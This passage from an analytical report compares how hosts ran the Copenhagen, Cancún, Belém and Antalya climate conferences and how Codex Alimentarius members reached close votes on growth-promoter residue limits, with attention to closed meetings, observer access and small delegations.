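Monheim describes several ways this could happen. Delegates who know where a text came from can explain it to their governments, and those who feel respected have less reason to attack the procedure. A president whom delegates trust can also take a risky decision, such as overruling a lone objector. Espinosa had long experience of multilateral talks and the support of 95 per cent of interviewees. Rasmussen had been prime minister for only a few months and told delegates during the closing night that he did not know "your rules". Danish officials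 admitted that the climate ministry and the prime minister's office had been intense rivals, and the climate minister's chief adviser resigned weeks before the conference. Mexico's president settled similar rivalries early.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The interviewees Monheim quotes spoke in 2011, when they knew how both conferences had ended, and people probably judge a process more kindly if it succeeded. Three other changes could also have produced the result at Cancún.

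Expectations were lower at Cancún than at Copenhagen. Few delegates expected a binding treaty, and the conference postponed the question of legal form to the next one, in Durban. This made agreement easier whatever Mexico did as host, because each government had less to lose by accepting a partial package.

The Accord also contained much of the substance later agreed at Cancún. The Indian Centre for Science and Environment's *What happened at Cancun* (2010) described the Mexican draft as "very similar to the Copenhagen Accord". Monheim agrees that the Accord was a "stepping stone" and reports that many negotiators said they had built on it. This suggests that the closed meetings at Copenhagen were more useful than their reputation implies. Interviewees told Monheim that the United States and the four emerging economies had argued constructively in their last session, after two weeks in which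 delegations had mostly defended fixed positions. The private talks helped to produce a compromise, and the trouble began when the countries that had negotiated it presented it to everyone else.

The third change was that smaller countries feared another failure would move climate policy into meetings of powerful states, where they would have no influence. Delegates told Raman privately that the UN talks might not recover from a second collapse, and many developing countries accepted the texts despite their concerns. Countries' basic interests in climate policy may have stayed the same, as Monheim says, but refusing the texts had become riskier.

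Monheim finds support in trade and biosafety talks, where a well-run conference also succeeded after a badly run one had failed. World trade ministers failed to agree at Seattle in 1999 but agreed at Doha in 2001, and biosafety negotiators failed at Cartagena in 1999 but agreed at Montreal in 2000. Because the successful conference came second each time, its negotiators also had the lessons of the earlier failure, and these cases cannot show whether those lessons or good management mattered more. Doha is also an awkward example of inclusion, because its hard bargaining took place among 23 invited governments.

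How the hosts ran the talks explains the number of objectors better than it explains the content of the agreements. Most countries in Copenhagen supported the Accord, but objections from a few governments meant that the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba and Nicaragua led the opposition. Mexico consulted this Latin American bloc during 2010, and of the four, only Bolivia tried to block the package at Cancún, although Cuba criticised it. Fear that the talks would collapse may also have influenced the other three, but it does not explain why complaints about procedure, which had lasted through the night in Copenhagen, came mainly from Bolivia a year later.

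### Observers: which doors are open

More than 40,000 people applied to attend the Copenhagen conference, in a building with room for 15,000. Over 21,000 of them were from non-governmental organisations. Many queued in the cold for six to nine hours, often without getting in, and in the last days the organisers admitted only a few campaigners. At Cancún, observers heard the president's regular progress reports at the same time as the delegates, which helped them follow the talks but did not get them into the small meetings.

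Governments discussed observer access again in 2011. Third World Network reported that the United States proposed opening the first informal meeting on any significant issue that had no contact group, while the EU wanted to keep the option of closed meetings. That June, the convention's implementation body recommended that at least the first and last informal consultations on such issues should be open to observers, but parties kept the right to close them. The rule lets observers hear the opening positions and the result, but the bargaining happens in between, so they can see how a text changed but often not who changed it.

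Even this access was unreliable. Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *On The Outside Looking In* (2012) that its members were often shut out of the real negotiations. It asked sympathetic delegates to demand a compelling reason whenever a session was closed to observers.

Delegates usually defend closed meetings by saying that a subject is sensitive, an argument close to the one economists have modelled for private talks. *Open or closed meetings* (Nasiritousi and Linnér, 2016) uses interviews and UN documents to examine this defence and finds it incomplete, since somebody has to decide which subjects count as sensitive and how a session becomes closed. The paper considers this decision as a way to negotiate efficiently, as a product of politics among states, and as a result of rules and habits inherited from earlier meetings, and each view explains a different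 part of the practice. The closure of a meeting is therefore weak evidence that its subject needed secrecy. The paper concludes that researchers should pay more attention to the institutions and to the politics of letting observers in.

### What side events can influence

Observers have much freer access to side events, the public talks and panels held alongside the negotiations. Schroeder and Lovell (2012), in *The role of non-nation-state actors and side events*, found that 60 to 75 per cent of official side events at recent climate conferences related directly to items under negotiation. The figure measures only subject matter, so a panel on forests counts even if no forest negotiator attended. Schroeder and Lovell judged the events effective for exchanging ideas and making contacts, but found that their format did not link observers' work to the official talks well enough.

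Taillandier, Groen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the formal spotlight*, reviewed 30 articles and identified 26 functions of side events, which they associated with the events' setting, processes, outcomes and impacts. Most of the articles dealt with the UN climate conferences, so the list may not apply as well elsewhere. It also describes what side events can do without showing how often they do it.

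A side event can give a delegate a new argument, a figure or a useful contact. To affect the decision, the delegate then has to turn the idea into a proposal and defend it where parties negotiate the wording. At Copenhagen, for example, the small island states demanded a 1.5°C limit on warming, and France said it had fought for a reference to it. The leaders kept 2°C as the goal in the Accord and included 1.5°C only as something to consider in a review by 2015.

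To trace a campaign group's influence in the same way, a researcher would have to follow an argument from a panel into a delegation's proposal and then into the adopted decision. At Copenhagen, an idea that had reached the working groups' drafts could still have disappeared on the last Friday, because the leaders did not base the Accord on those drafts.

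## Belém 2025 and Antalya 2026: disputed climate items moved off the agenda

At Copenhagen and Cancún, governments fought hardest over the final text. More recent climate conferences have also had trouble adopting an agenda, which requires consensus and must happen before formal negotiations can start. At COP30, the annual conference held in Belém in November 2025, Brazil avoided a fight over the agenda by moving the most disputed subjects into presidency consultations, which the host's team leads on matters outside the agenda. At COP31 in Antalya a year later, under a presidency shared by Türkiye and Australia, governments rejected the presidency's main text.

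### Belém: an agenda without the hard questions

Governments had proposed a record eight extra items for Belém, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Many participants wondered whether talks would begin, since any government that disliked one new item could hold up the whole agenda. On 10 November, the opening day, the presidency offered a compromise in which the parties would adopt the agenda without the disputed items. The presidency would hold open consultations on four of them together, and consult separately on Africa's special needs and on a yearly dialogue about mountains. Honduras, Papua New Guinea and Suriname withdrew a proposal on finance for forests.

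The parties accepted, and consultations on the four items began the same day. By Tuesday, negotiators were working on emission cuts, adaptation and finance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025). The table shows who requested each item and what it led to. The Like-Minded Developing Countries are a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia.

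| Disputed item | Proposed by | What the conference decided |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries' duty to provide finance, under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement | Like-Minded Developing Countries | A two-year work programme on climate finance as a whole, including Article 9.1 |
| Trade restrictions that countries impose unilaterally on climate grounds | Like-Minded Developing Countries | A statement that such measures should not be disguised trade barriers; talks at three later sessions and a high-level event in 2028 |
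| The gap between national climate plans and the 1.5°C goal | Alliance of Small Island States | Two initiatives to speed up the plans, led by past and present presidencies |
| A summary of countries' first progress reports | European Union | Covered by the same two initiatives |

The proposers were sure of a hearing but gave up the right to have unfinished items carried over. Under the draft rules that the parties apply, an agenda item that a conference does not finish goes automatically onto the next conference's agenda. An item in presidency consultations has no such guarantee, and its progress depends a good deal on whether the presidency writes it into a text.

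Some governments objected to this. In a separate discussion on how to organise the meetings, the least developed countries complained that the presidency had decided to "throw out" some agenda items, and asked for a process driven by the parties. The Like-Minded Developing Countries continued to support a dedicated agenda item on trade measures. Consultations on Africa's special needs produced no agreement, largely because other developing countries objected. The small island states pointed out that 33 of the 54 African countries already counted as least developed, which gave them better access to finance. Pakistan was dismayed that developing countries had to compete with each other. The conference recorded the lack of consensus in its report.

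### How four items became one package

Túlio Andrade, a member of the Brazilian presidency's team, led consultations on the four items, which governments had worded, on seven days between 10 and 17 November. At first, governments argued for their own proposals. On 14 and 15 November, the presidency asked them to speak instead on three broad themes of its own: the Paris Agreement's tenth anniversary, the move from negotiation to implementation, and the response to urgency. On the 17th, Andrade said that later sessions would deal with priorities for a "Mutirão decision", named after an Indigenous concept of collective mobilisation, and with whatever else the parties needed for a balanced outcome.

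The presidency then drafted the decision. It hoped to finish this part two days early, but on Wednesday 19 November delegates found no text and a nearly empty schedule (Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues 2025, *Belém Climate Change Conference*). An expected plenary never took place. A new draft appeared early on Friday, the last scheduled day, but most parties disliked it. The president, André Corrêa do Lago, consulted through the night, and the conference adopted the decision on Saturday 22 November.

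Bundling did allow some trading. On Friday the EU said it would move beyond its "comfort zone" on adaptation finance if the conference delivered on emission cuts. The final text called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035 and urged developed countries to increase what they provide. Outsiders can check the deadline, but the text gave no starting figure and did not say how much each country owed. The new work programme and the trade talks are easier to check because they have dates, but they commit governments mainly to further discussion.

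The method also let the other negotiations go ahead. The parties created a mechanism on "just transition", meaning support for workers and communities as economies move away from fossil fuels, and adopted a new gender action plan. They might still have agreed on both after a long fight over the agenda, but they would have had less time to negotiate them.

### Fossil fuels and forests

Colombia led a coalition of more than 80 countries that wanted the conference to address the phase-out of fossil fuels. Many delegations proposed a roadmap for how countries would make the transition. The EU, a Latin American group that includes Colombia and Panama, and a group that includes Switzerland all opposed Friday's draft because it did not mention a phase-out. The Arab Group said that any text targeting a sector of its members' economies was "off the table". The Like-Minded Developing Countries replied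 that developed countries should reach net zero emissions by 2030, leaving more room for others. The adopted decision did not mention a phase-out.

Because decisions required consensus, the proposal's 80 supporters had no formal advantage over its opponents. They could have blocked the whole package, as the EU did a year later, but they would also have lost the work on finance and trade. Most only complained in the closing plenary, where Colombia asked what message a "COP of truth" sent by ignoring the main cause of warming.

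Provisions on ending deforestation were also dropped despite wide support. The three countries that had withdrawn their proposal on forest finance had given up a chance to pursue part of this subject formally. A formal item would not have guaranteed agreement, but if left unfinished, it would have returned to the agenda in Antalya.

Corrêa do Lago announced two roadmaps in the closing plenary, one on moving away from fossil fuels and one on deforestation. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, notes that the presidency took sole responsibility for them. The parties had not adopted them, so no country had to take part. Corrêa do Lago promised to report on them at COP31, where the fossil fuel roadmap became the main point of dispute.

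### Two years of expert work and a list of 59 indicators

The Paris Agreement includes a Global Goal on Adaptation, which is about how well countries cope with the effects of climate change. Adaptation has no obvious single measure, unlike emissions cuts, so governments and experts spent two years narrowing down a set of indicators. The experts brought a list of 100 to Belém. Governments disagreed about whether the list was ready, whether to count the money and technology that poor countries receive, and what work should follow.

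Negotiators discussed the list in informal consultations on five days, and ministers then took over. On Friday 21 November the presidency introduced a new text with 59 indicators. Grupo Sur, which includes Argentina and Uruguay, rejected it the same day. The group said that the parties had no part in writing the new list, and that the presidency had not simply selected 59 of the experts' 100 indicators. Switzerland later also objected that the list was not simply a selection from the experts' 100, and said that governments had had little time to read the final version.

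In Saturday's plenary, Corrêa do Lago declared the decision adopted. Panama and Uruguay said they had raised their flags beforehand and that those on the podium had ignored them. Panama called the text "a rough draft" that erased two years of expert work. The EU said it could not accept the decision, and Sierra Leone called the indicators unclear and in many cases unusable. Colombia complained that it, too, had been ignored over a separate decision on emission cuts.

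Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for more than an hour. When he returned, he said he had not known about the points of order, but that the secretariat had confirmed that the decisions stood. He recorded the objections, proposed further work on the indicators in June 2026, and asked the secretariat to write guidance on best practice. Saudi Arabia and India warned against renegotiating decisions after their adoption. The African Group and the least developed countries supported the president's plan, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries.

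At Cancún, Bolivia objected before the president overruled it, but the objectors in Belém spoke after the gavel, too late to prevent consensus. The episode is also a harder problem for inclusion than a closed meeting, because these countries had been present for two years and their experts had influenced the earlier list, but someone else drafted the final text and they could not correct it in time.

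The decision describes the indicators as voluntary and schedules a review of them in 2029, after the next global assessment of progress. They are therefore hard to treat as commitments, and Sierra Leone's objection suggests that some would not measure progress reliably. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported that adaptation remained among the most contentious subjects at the next session in June 2026, where many diplomats also complained that trust in the process had weakened.

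### Antalya: one text, two presidencies

Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host COP31. Under their compromise, Türkiye hosted the conference in Antalya with its minister Murat Kurum as president, and Australia's Chris Bowen became "President of Negotiations". If the two disagreed, they were to consult until both were satisfied.

Their planned centrepiece was the Antalya Pact, a cover decision, or broad political statement that the presidency initiates alongside the formal agenda items. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, traces the recent run of these decisions to Glasgow in 2021 and argues that they are hasty, carry less weight than negotiated outcomes and have no means of monitoring. Belém's cover decision does not entirely fit that description, because it set up a formal work programme on finance. But Antalya fits Pardikar's wider point well, that a presidency stakes its reputation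 on a text that nobody had to put on the agenda.

The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would probably exceed it in the coming years, according to Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*. It aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035 and to expand carbon dioxide capture. It did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, which governments had accepted in Dubai in 2023.

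### The last two nights

The fullest account of the closed talks is Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network. It relies on unnamed sources, and the network sympathizes with developing countries. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) is an eyewitness account of the closing plenary that uses the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of who objected. These two accounts and news reports allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of events.

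By Saturday 21 November, a day after the scheduled end, delegates had seen no new texts since Thursday. Chatterjee and Kung write that the presidency had also not consulted several developing-country groups since then, and that these groups suspected it was talking only to developed countries. That evening the EU and some small island and least developed countries told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. Chatterjee and Kung's sources also accused the EU of using a "threatening tone" with one developing country.

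Negotiators from the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group and members of the small island and least developed groups then asked the Australians to release the texts and leave out anything without consensus, including voluntary initiatives such as the roadmap. One negotiator suggested that the presidency could issue its own declaration. The G77 and China next met the Turkish side, and one frustrated negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over the negotiations. The presidency released the texts early on Sunday. A last huddle, which included the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Fiji and Panama, did not settle the cover decision.

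The plenary opened on Sunday afternoon. Kurum had barely begun to introduce the Pact when Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, took the floor for the EU. *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change* (Kurmelovs, 2026) reports that O'Brien called it "unconscionable" that the text did not mention fossil fuels. Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Norway were among the others that objected. Kurum then interrupted Ghana's minister about a minute into the African Group's statement and at first ignored the group's point of order. The group objected because the text had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year for adaptation and gave no clear baseline for the promise to triple adaptation finance.

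Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU's brinkmanship. Their account of the EU's threat fits its public position. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, told reporters on Saturday that there would be a good deal or no deal. The African Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries said they would have accepted the Pact despite its weaknesses on finance, so the EU and its allies prevented consensus on the floor.

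*COP31* (2026), from the specialist climate news site Carbon Brief, gives a wider list of those responsible. It reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the Pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels and to increasing climate finance. The vulnerable nations are hard to describe as followers of the EU. Before the plenary, Tuvalu's climate minister had called language on fossil fuels a "red line". Opponents of the roadmap had also threatened behind the scenes to withhold consensus if the text included voluntary initiatives, so the presidency faced a refusal whichever text it chose.

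Both camps seem to have overstated their numbers. Around 130 countries had backed a letter asking the conference to reflect the Dubai commitment, and some news reports treated all of them as opponents of the Pact. The COP Observatory found that far fewer objected. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 countries in the groups that did not support the roadmap. The climate convention has 198 parties, so if both figures were right, at least 30 countries would be on both lists. Some may have supported the letter's general request but not a roadmap. Others may have belonged to a group whose spokesperson took a different position from theirs.

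The two camps might still have traded wording on fossil fuels for money, as the EU had offered to do in Belém, but people from both sides would have had to work on one text together. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the camps instead visited the presidency in turn on the decisive Saturday evening, and some developing countries did not know what the others had heard. The shared presidency probably made this worse, because delegations could lobby the Australians and the Turks separately.

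### What the parties still adopted

The conference closed about two days late, making it the longest in the history of the talks, but not all of its other work failed along with the Pact.

| Result | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Adopted | The finance work programme; just transition; adaptation indicators and national adaptation plans; the Adaptation Fund and Green Climate Fund; loss and damage; aligning financial flows with climate goals; seven decisions on technology, including the host of the Climate Technology Centre |
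| Not agreed, and automatically on the next agenda | The work programme on emission cuts; what national climate plans should contain; how the talks take decisions |
| Not agreed | The side effects of climate policies on other economies; guidance to the Global Environment Facility, a fund |
| Rejected | The Antalya Pact |

Carbon Brief calls several of the adopted outcomes limited or procedural, and Chatterjee and Kung call them weak. The target of 35 per cent electricity continued outside the negotiations as a pledge, becoming a coalition text much as the Copenhagen Accord had. Carbon Brief puts the number of countries that signed it at around 80, and Kurmelovs at 90.

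The item on how the talks take decisions had already failed in Belém, where the presidency reported that views still diverged and passed it to Antalya. The Antalya conference has now passed it on again. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed allowing a vote as a "last resort" when every effort at consensus has failed, and the parties have held that proposal in abeyance since 2018. Any change needs the agreement of governments that benefit from being able to block decisions, which is probably why the subject returns each year without a result.

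### Small delegations and parallel rooms

Governments registered 23,509 delegates to attend the Belém conference in person, or about 120 for each country present. Delegations vary greatly in size, and UN funding typically covers only three people from each of the least developed countries. Not all registered delegates negotiate, so the figures overstate how many people the larger countries can send into negotiations.

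Even a few extra negotiators matter because many meetings overlap. The Bulletin's summary lists at least 11 separate consultations on 14 November, on subjects from adaptation indicators to carbon trading. Up to six formal meetings may run at once, so three delegates can cover at most half of them, and fewer if one is in a caucus, talking to a minister or resting. On the evening of 19 November, negotiators were still working on two carbon-market items, advice for developing countries on their reports, and the Climate Technology Centre while the presidency prepared its package. Much of this took place in informal informals, which a delegation may learn of only from colleagues who are already there.

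When open sessions overlap, a delegate can catch up from a webcast or an observer's notes. Closed sessions leave no such record, so a delegation that chooses one room loses its direct influence in the others and often doesn't learn who asked for what. Small delegations usually pool their efforts through country groups, with one member following finance and another adaptation. This works as long as the group agrees. In Antalya, members of the small island and least developed groups were split between the two camps on the roadmap, and a negotiator warned the presidency not to treat a visit from a few members as the position of the whole group.

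Critics describe late-night sessions and overruns as "negotiation by exhaustion", because large delegations can work in shifts while smaller ones accept texts they have hardly read. By the last weekend in Antalya, many delegations were leaving, and Chatterjee and Kung report concern that the plenary might lose its quorum, the minimum attendance it needs to take decisions.

Size explains less than these figures might suggest. The EU can staff nearly every room, but it failed to get a fossil fuel phase-out into either cover decision and could not stop the adaptation indicators. One delegate who is in the right room and knows the rules can block a text, and the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu could do this as well as a large state. A lone objector can still be overruled, as Bolivia was at Cancún, so small states also need allies.

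Outside experts can make up for some of the staff that small delegations lack. In 1994 the Alliance of Small Island States put forward the first draft protocol to the climate convention, with advice from lawyers at the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development in London. A good draft can help a small group influence talks it cannot fully attend. In Belém, however, the experts' list of indicators lost its influence once ministers and the presidency took over, so a small delegation then needed someone in the late consultations.

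Governments in Belém asked the secretariat to keep grouping workshops and other required events so that developing countries could attend more of them, and to seek enough money for participation. These requests cover events the secretariat plans in advance. They do not limit how many closed drafting groups can meet at once in the last days of a conference.

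## Codex Alimentarius: working groups, caucuses and close votes on food standards

Governments set international food standards in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up in 1963 to protect consumers and promote fair trade in food. It has 189 members, including the EU. Unlike the climate talks, the Commission has a rule for voting and has used it. It tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails it can adopt a standard by simple majority. A government that expects to win a vote has less reason to compromise in the small meetings beforehand.

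### Why voluntary standards matter

Codex standards set, for example, how much of a pesticide may remain on fruit or what a food label must show. Countries are free to ignore them, but WTO agreements have referred to them since 1995, and a country with stricter rules may face a legal challenge and have to justify those rules scientifically. Poorer countries often copy Codex texts into their own law word for word (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*).

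A standard can have this legal weight even if some members voted against it. In a 2002 dispute about which fish traders could sell as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard can count as an international standard even if it was not adopted by consensus. The case fell under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, but Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, see good reasons to extend the ruling's reasoning to the agreement on food safety.

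A proposed standard normally goes through eight steps. The Commission approves the work (Step 1), the secretariat arranges a first draft (Step 2), members and observers comment (Step 3), and a specialist committee revises the draft (Step 4). The Commission can then adopt it provisionally (Step 5). A second round of comments and committee work follows (Steps 6 and 7) before the Commission makes the final decision (Step 8). The Commission can skip the second round if the committee recommends it.

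Working groups that report to the committees do much of the detailed drafting. Electronic working groups exchange drafts online between sessions, and physical working groups meet in person, often just before a session. Codex Alimentarius' *Information for delegates* says that a committee's chair may also invite parties who disagree to meet informally during the session.

### Who holds the pen in a working group

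The US Department of Agriculture's *Report of the U.S. Delegate* (2023) describes the week the committee on food additives met in Hong Kong, with a Chinese official as chair. The United States chaired both the electronic and the physical working group on the main additives standard, which sets how much of each additive different foods may contain. The physical group made recommendations on more than 750 entries. The committee then sent 418 entries to the Commission for adoption and 34 for revocation, and dropped 329.

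Any delegation could challenge an entry, but a committee cannot reopen hundreds of them in five days, so most probably passed as the working group had proposed them. Only 35 countries and the EU attended, fewer than one in five Codex members. The committee also decided that the next physical working group would meet for a day and a half and work only in English.

The Hong Kong session was the committee's first in person for four years, and USDA credits sidebar discussions with helping to settle several old disputes. One concerned trisodium citrate, an additive that stabilises heat-treated milk. In 2019 the Commission had sent the proposal back because African countries doubted that milk needed it. In Hong Kong the US delegation met the African members present, Kenya and Senegal, and argued that an additive could be justified even if some countries did not use it. Kenya and Senegal let the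 proposal go forward but recorded a reservation. The committee then noted in its report that the Commission should not reopen the question.

Two delegations thus settled an objection that African countries had raised as a group, and the note made it harder for the absent countries to object later. The opponents may still have influenced the text. According to FAO (2023), the version the Commission adopted limits the additive to sterilised and UHT milk and caps the amount.

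Additives in wine had divided the committee for about a decade. The EU wanted limits to match those of an international wine organisation, but the United States did not want Codex to defer to an outside body. In 2022 the two agreed to write a paper with Chile. They returned with a note stating that some members also follow the wine organisation's code. Brazil, Canada and Japan worried about the precedent, but the committee accepted the note. The main opponents had drafted the compromise together a year ahead, but the other members could still debate it in open session.

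### Ractopamine: friends of the chair, then a vote

Ractopamine is a feed drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. Codex sets maximum residue limits for such drugs, the largest amounts that may remain in meat, but does not decide whether farmers may use them. An independent panel of scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, assessed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and found the proposed limits safe. It estimated that people would take in about half the safe amount.

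The United States and other exporters wanted the limits, but the EU and China opposed them. China pointed to residues in pig lungs, which the limits did not cover, and the EU cited doubts raised by its own food safety agency. Opponents also argued that Codex should consider what consumers wanted.

In 2010 the Commission failed to reach consensus, and its chair proposed a friends-of-the-chair group to look for a solution. The group's members were Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Ghana, Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Tunisia and the United States, according to the Commission's report on its 2011 session, reproduced in part by the University of Reading (2011). Two observers also took part, one representing the animal drug industry and the other consumer groups.

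The group had a fairly balanced membership, but it failed. After several meetings it produced two proposals, which left the Commission where it had been a year before. Ghana thanked the chair for a process that had brought critical issues to light. The EU complained of irregularities and said the process had not always been transparent or neutral. The chair replied that she had tried to be transparent throughout.

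The possibility of a vote probably made compromise harder, because a side that needs only a majority can leave the others out, as the students did in the laboratory experiments. The ractopamine negotiators did not know whether they would need a majority or everyone's agreement, so supporters of the limits could hope to win a vote later and opponents could hope that members would refuse to hold one.

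Codex rules allow a vote on a standard only after every effort to reach consensus has failed. In July 2011 the United States asked for a vote on the limits. Some delegations said they would accept the limits but did not want to vote, because a vote would damage Codex's credibility. FAO's lawyer advised that the chair should judge whether members had tried hard enough to reach consensus, although the Commission could overrule the chair. The chair asked members to vote on whether to hold a vote. According to Alemanno and Capodieci, members first chose a secret ballot by 64 votes to 54, then decided by 68 to 59 not to vote on the limits that year. The Office of the US Trade Representative and the US Department of Agriculture said in a joint statement that political considerations should not cloud Codex decisions.

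Ghana requested a vote in July 2012, and this time the members agreed to hold one. They adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records no substantive change in delegations' stated positions that year. Yet nine more members than in 2011 voted to proceed to a decision, and four fewer voted against. It is hard to tell whether lobbying, frustration or different attendance explains this, because the ballots were secret, as the EU had requested. A secret ballot protects small countries from pressure by a trading partner, but it also prevents outsiders from learning how their own government voted.

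The EU casts one vote for each of its member states present, so it had 27 votes in 2011. If it also cast 27 against the limits in 2012, only 40 other members voted with it. China had told the Commission that China and the EU together produced 70 per cent of the world's pork and ate more than 70 per cent of it. The losing side therefore probably represented most of the market for pork, one of the two meats concerned.

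### Zilpaterol: how waiting a year lowered the threshold

The next dispute began at the same 2012 session with an argument about the agenda. Supporters wanted the scientists to assess zilpaterol, a growth promoter for cattle. The EU and others objected that this would waste time and money, since the EU would block consensus on any limits. The United States answered that nobody should prejudge a decision before the scientists had reported. If the EU had won, Codex would probably never have had a zilpaterol proposal to vote on, which would have been an example of the nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described. FAO's lawyer advised that Codex had always listed substances that met its criteria, and the Commission put zilpaterol on the list.

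The committee on veterinary drugs later failed to agree on limits at a virtual meeting, where it could not vote. The Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, and the vice-chairs then held informal consultations and reluctantly concluded that members should prepare for a vote. Days before the debate, Wearne set out the order of the questions in a letter to all members and observers, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022).

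Some members wanted to adopt the limits in one go, combining Step 5 with Step 8. Wearne split this into three questions. The first was whether to adopt the limits provisionally, which needed a simple majority. The second was whether to skip Steps 6 and 7. The veterinary committee had not recommended this, so it would need an exception to the rules, which required a two-thirds majority. The third was final adoption, which again needed only a simple majority.

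In November 2022, 87 members voted to adopt the limits provisionally, according to Agri-Pulse, a US farming news service. Supporters then sought an exception to the rules, which also needed 87 votes but got 84. At least three members who had voted for the limits therefore did not vote for the exception.

Wearne and the vice-chairs held informal regional consultations with nearly 90 members during 2023 and reported "a sense of impatience" to settle the matter. Wearne's next note, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Discussion of Draft MRLs for Zilpaterol Hydrochloride at CAC46*, reduced the issue to two questions, each needing a simple majority. The Commission had kept the draft for a year instead of returning it to the committee, so it had no steps left to skip and did not need a two-thirds majority.

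Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist, describes the final debate. Members agreed almost unanimously that the scientific assessment was sound, though Thailand and others said it covered too few animal tissues. At the last moment Britain, with support from China, proposed a footnote that would have said countries should trade zilpaterol meat only by mutual agreement. The FAO and WHO legal offices generally advised against footnotes about how a standard was adopted, although the chair noted that this one dealt with how the standard would be applied. Some delegations feared the footnote would create "second class standards", and others complained that it came too late. The same session adopted the wine additives with the note that the EU and the United States had worked out well in advance.

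The Commission adopted the zilpaterol limits by 88 votes to 49, or 64 per cent of the votes cast. A year earlier, supporters had needed two-thirds to adopt them. The consultations and the delay seem to have changed few votes, but the delay lowered the majority required.

| Session | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, ractopamine | Vote on the limits at this session? | Refused: 59 for, 68 against, 9 abstained |
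| 2012, ractopamine | Hold the votes by secret ballot? | Agreed: 92 for, 41 against |
| 2012, ractopamine | Vote on the limits at this session? | Agreed: 68 for, 64 against |
| 2012, ractopamine | Adopt the limits? | Adopted: 69 for, 67 against, 7 abstained |
| 2022, zilpaterol | Adopt provisionally (Step 5)? | Adopted: 87 for |
| 2022, zilpaterol | Change the rules to allow final adoption now? | Refused: 84 for, 87 needed |
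| 2023, zilpaterol | Advance the limits to Step 8? | Agreed: 86 for, 51 against, 11 abstained |
| 2023, zilpaterol | Adopt the limits? | Adopted: 88 for, 49 against, 11 abstained |

After the 2023 vote, 22 American farm and food organisations thanked their government in a letter published by NASDA, the association of US state agriculture departments. They credited officials with years of work and "the outreach necessary to build a robust coalition" in Rome. The organisations may have exaggerated, since they will need the officials' help again, and the 2023 result was similar to the one in 2022. The US government campaigned even though Merck, the drug's maker, had suspended sales in the United States years before.

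Outside voices included consumer groups as well as industry. According to Agri-Pulse, the European consumer organisation BEUC did much of the talking for the EU delegation in 2022, which frustrated US officials.

### What the votes did to acceptance

The EU called the 2012 procedure regrettable and kept its ban on ractopamine. It argued that standards could apply universally only if everyone accepted them (*Statement by the EU on ractopamine*, published by the pig farming website 3tres3, 2012). That October, EU ministers formally regretted the decision, which had passed by "merely two votes" (3tres3, 2012). Other countries said they would also continue to refuse the drug.

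Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* described the vote as a win for three exporters, the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge another country's ban. About six weeks after the vote, Taiwan announced plans to allow limited residues in imported beef. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Codex decision helped.

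Any laboratory can check meat against the zilpaterol limits of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 3.3 of kidney and 3.5 of liver, but no country has promised to apply them. According to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023), countries can leave them out of their law altogether. The United Arab Emirates told the Commission that it intended to ban imports of meat containing the drug. Some developing countries that do not permit the drug at home wanted the limits so that they could test imported meat against them.

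A government that loses a vote can thus keep its ban, which probably explains why close votes did not drive members out of Codex. Members also kept reaching consensus on other subjects, and in 2023 the Commission adopted everything else its committees had sent for final adoption. Without a vote, a decision can take many years. Limits for a hormone that increases cows' milk production reached Step 8 in 1995, and in 2012 the Commission was still asking for another scientific review.

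### Counting who takes part

Most Codex texts never go to a vote, so researchers have also counted who attends the committees. Boatwright and colleagues studied the guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the symbols or warnings that show shoppers whether a food is high in sugar, salt or fat. They used the participant lists from five meetings of the labelling committee between 2016 and 2023, and coded the arguments in 60 Codex documents.

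On average, 61 countries attended each meeting, of which 48 per cent were high-income and 5 per cent low-income. In national delegations, 60 per cent of delegates came from ministries other than health, such as agriculture or trade. Health ministries supplied 13.5 per cent, the food industry 16 per cent and civil society groups less than 1 per cent. Coca-Cola had people in 16 countries' delegations and the formula maker Abbott in 17.

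Industry also had a large majority among observers. Its share is 63 per cent in the study's results section and 84 per cent in its abstract, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Seven industry organisations attended all five meetings, but no civil society organisation did.

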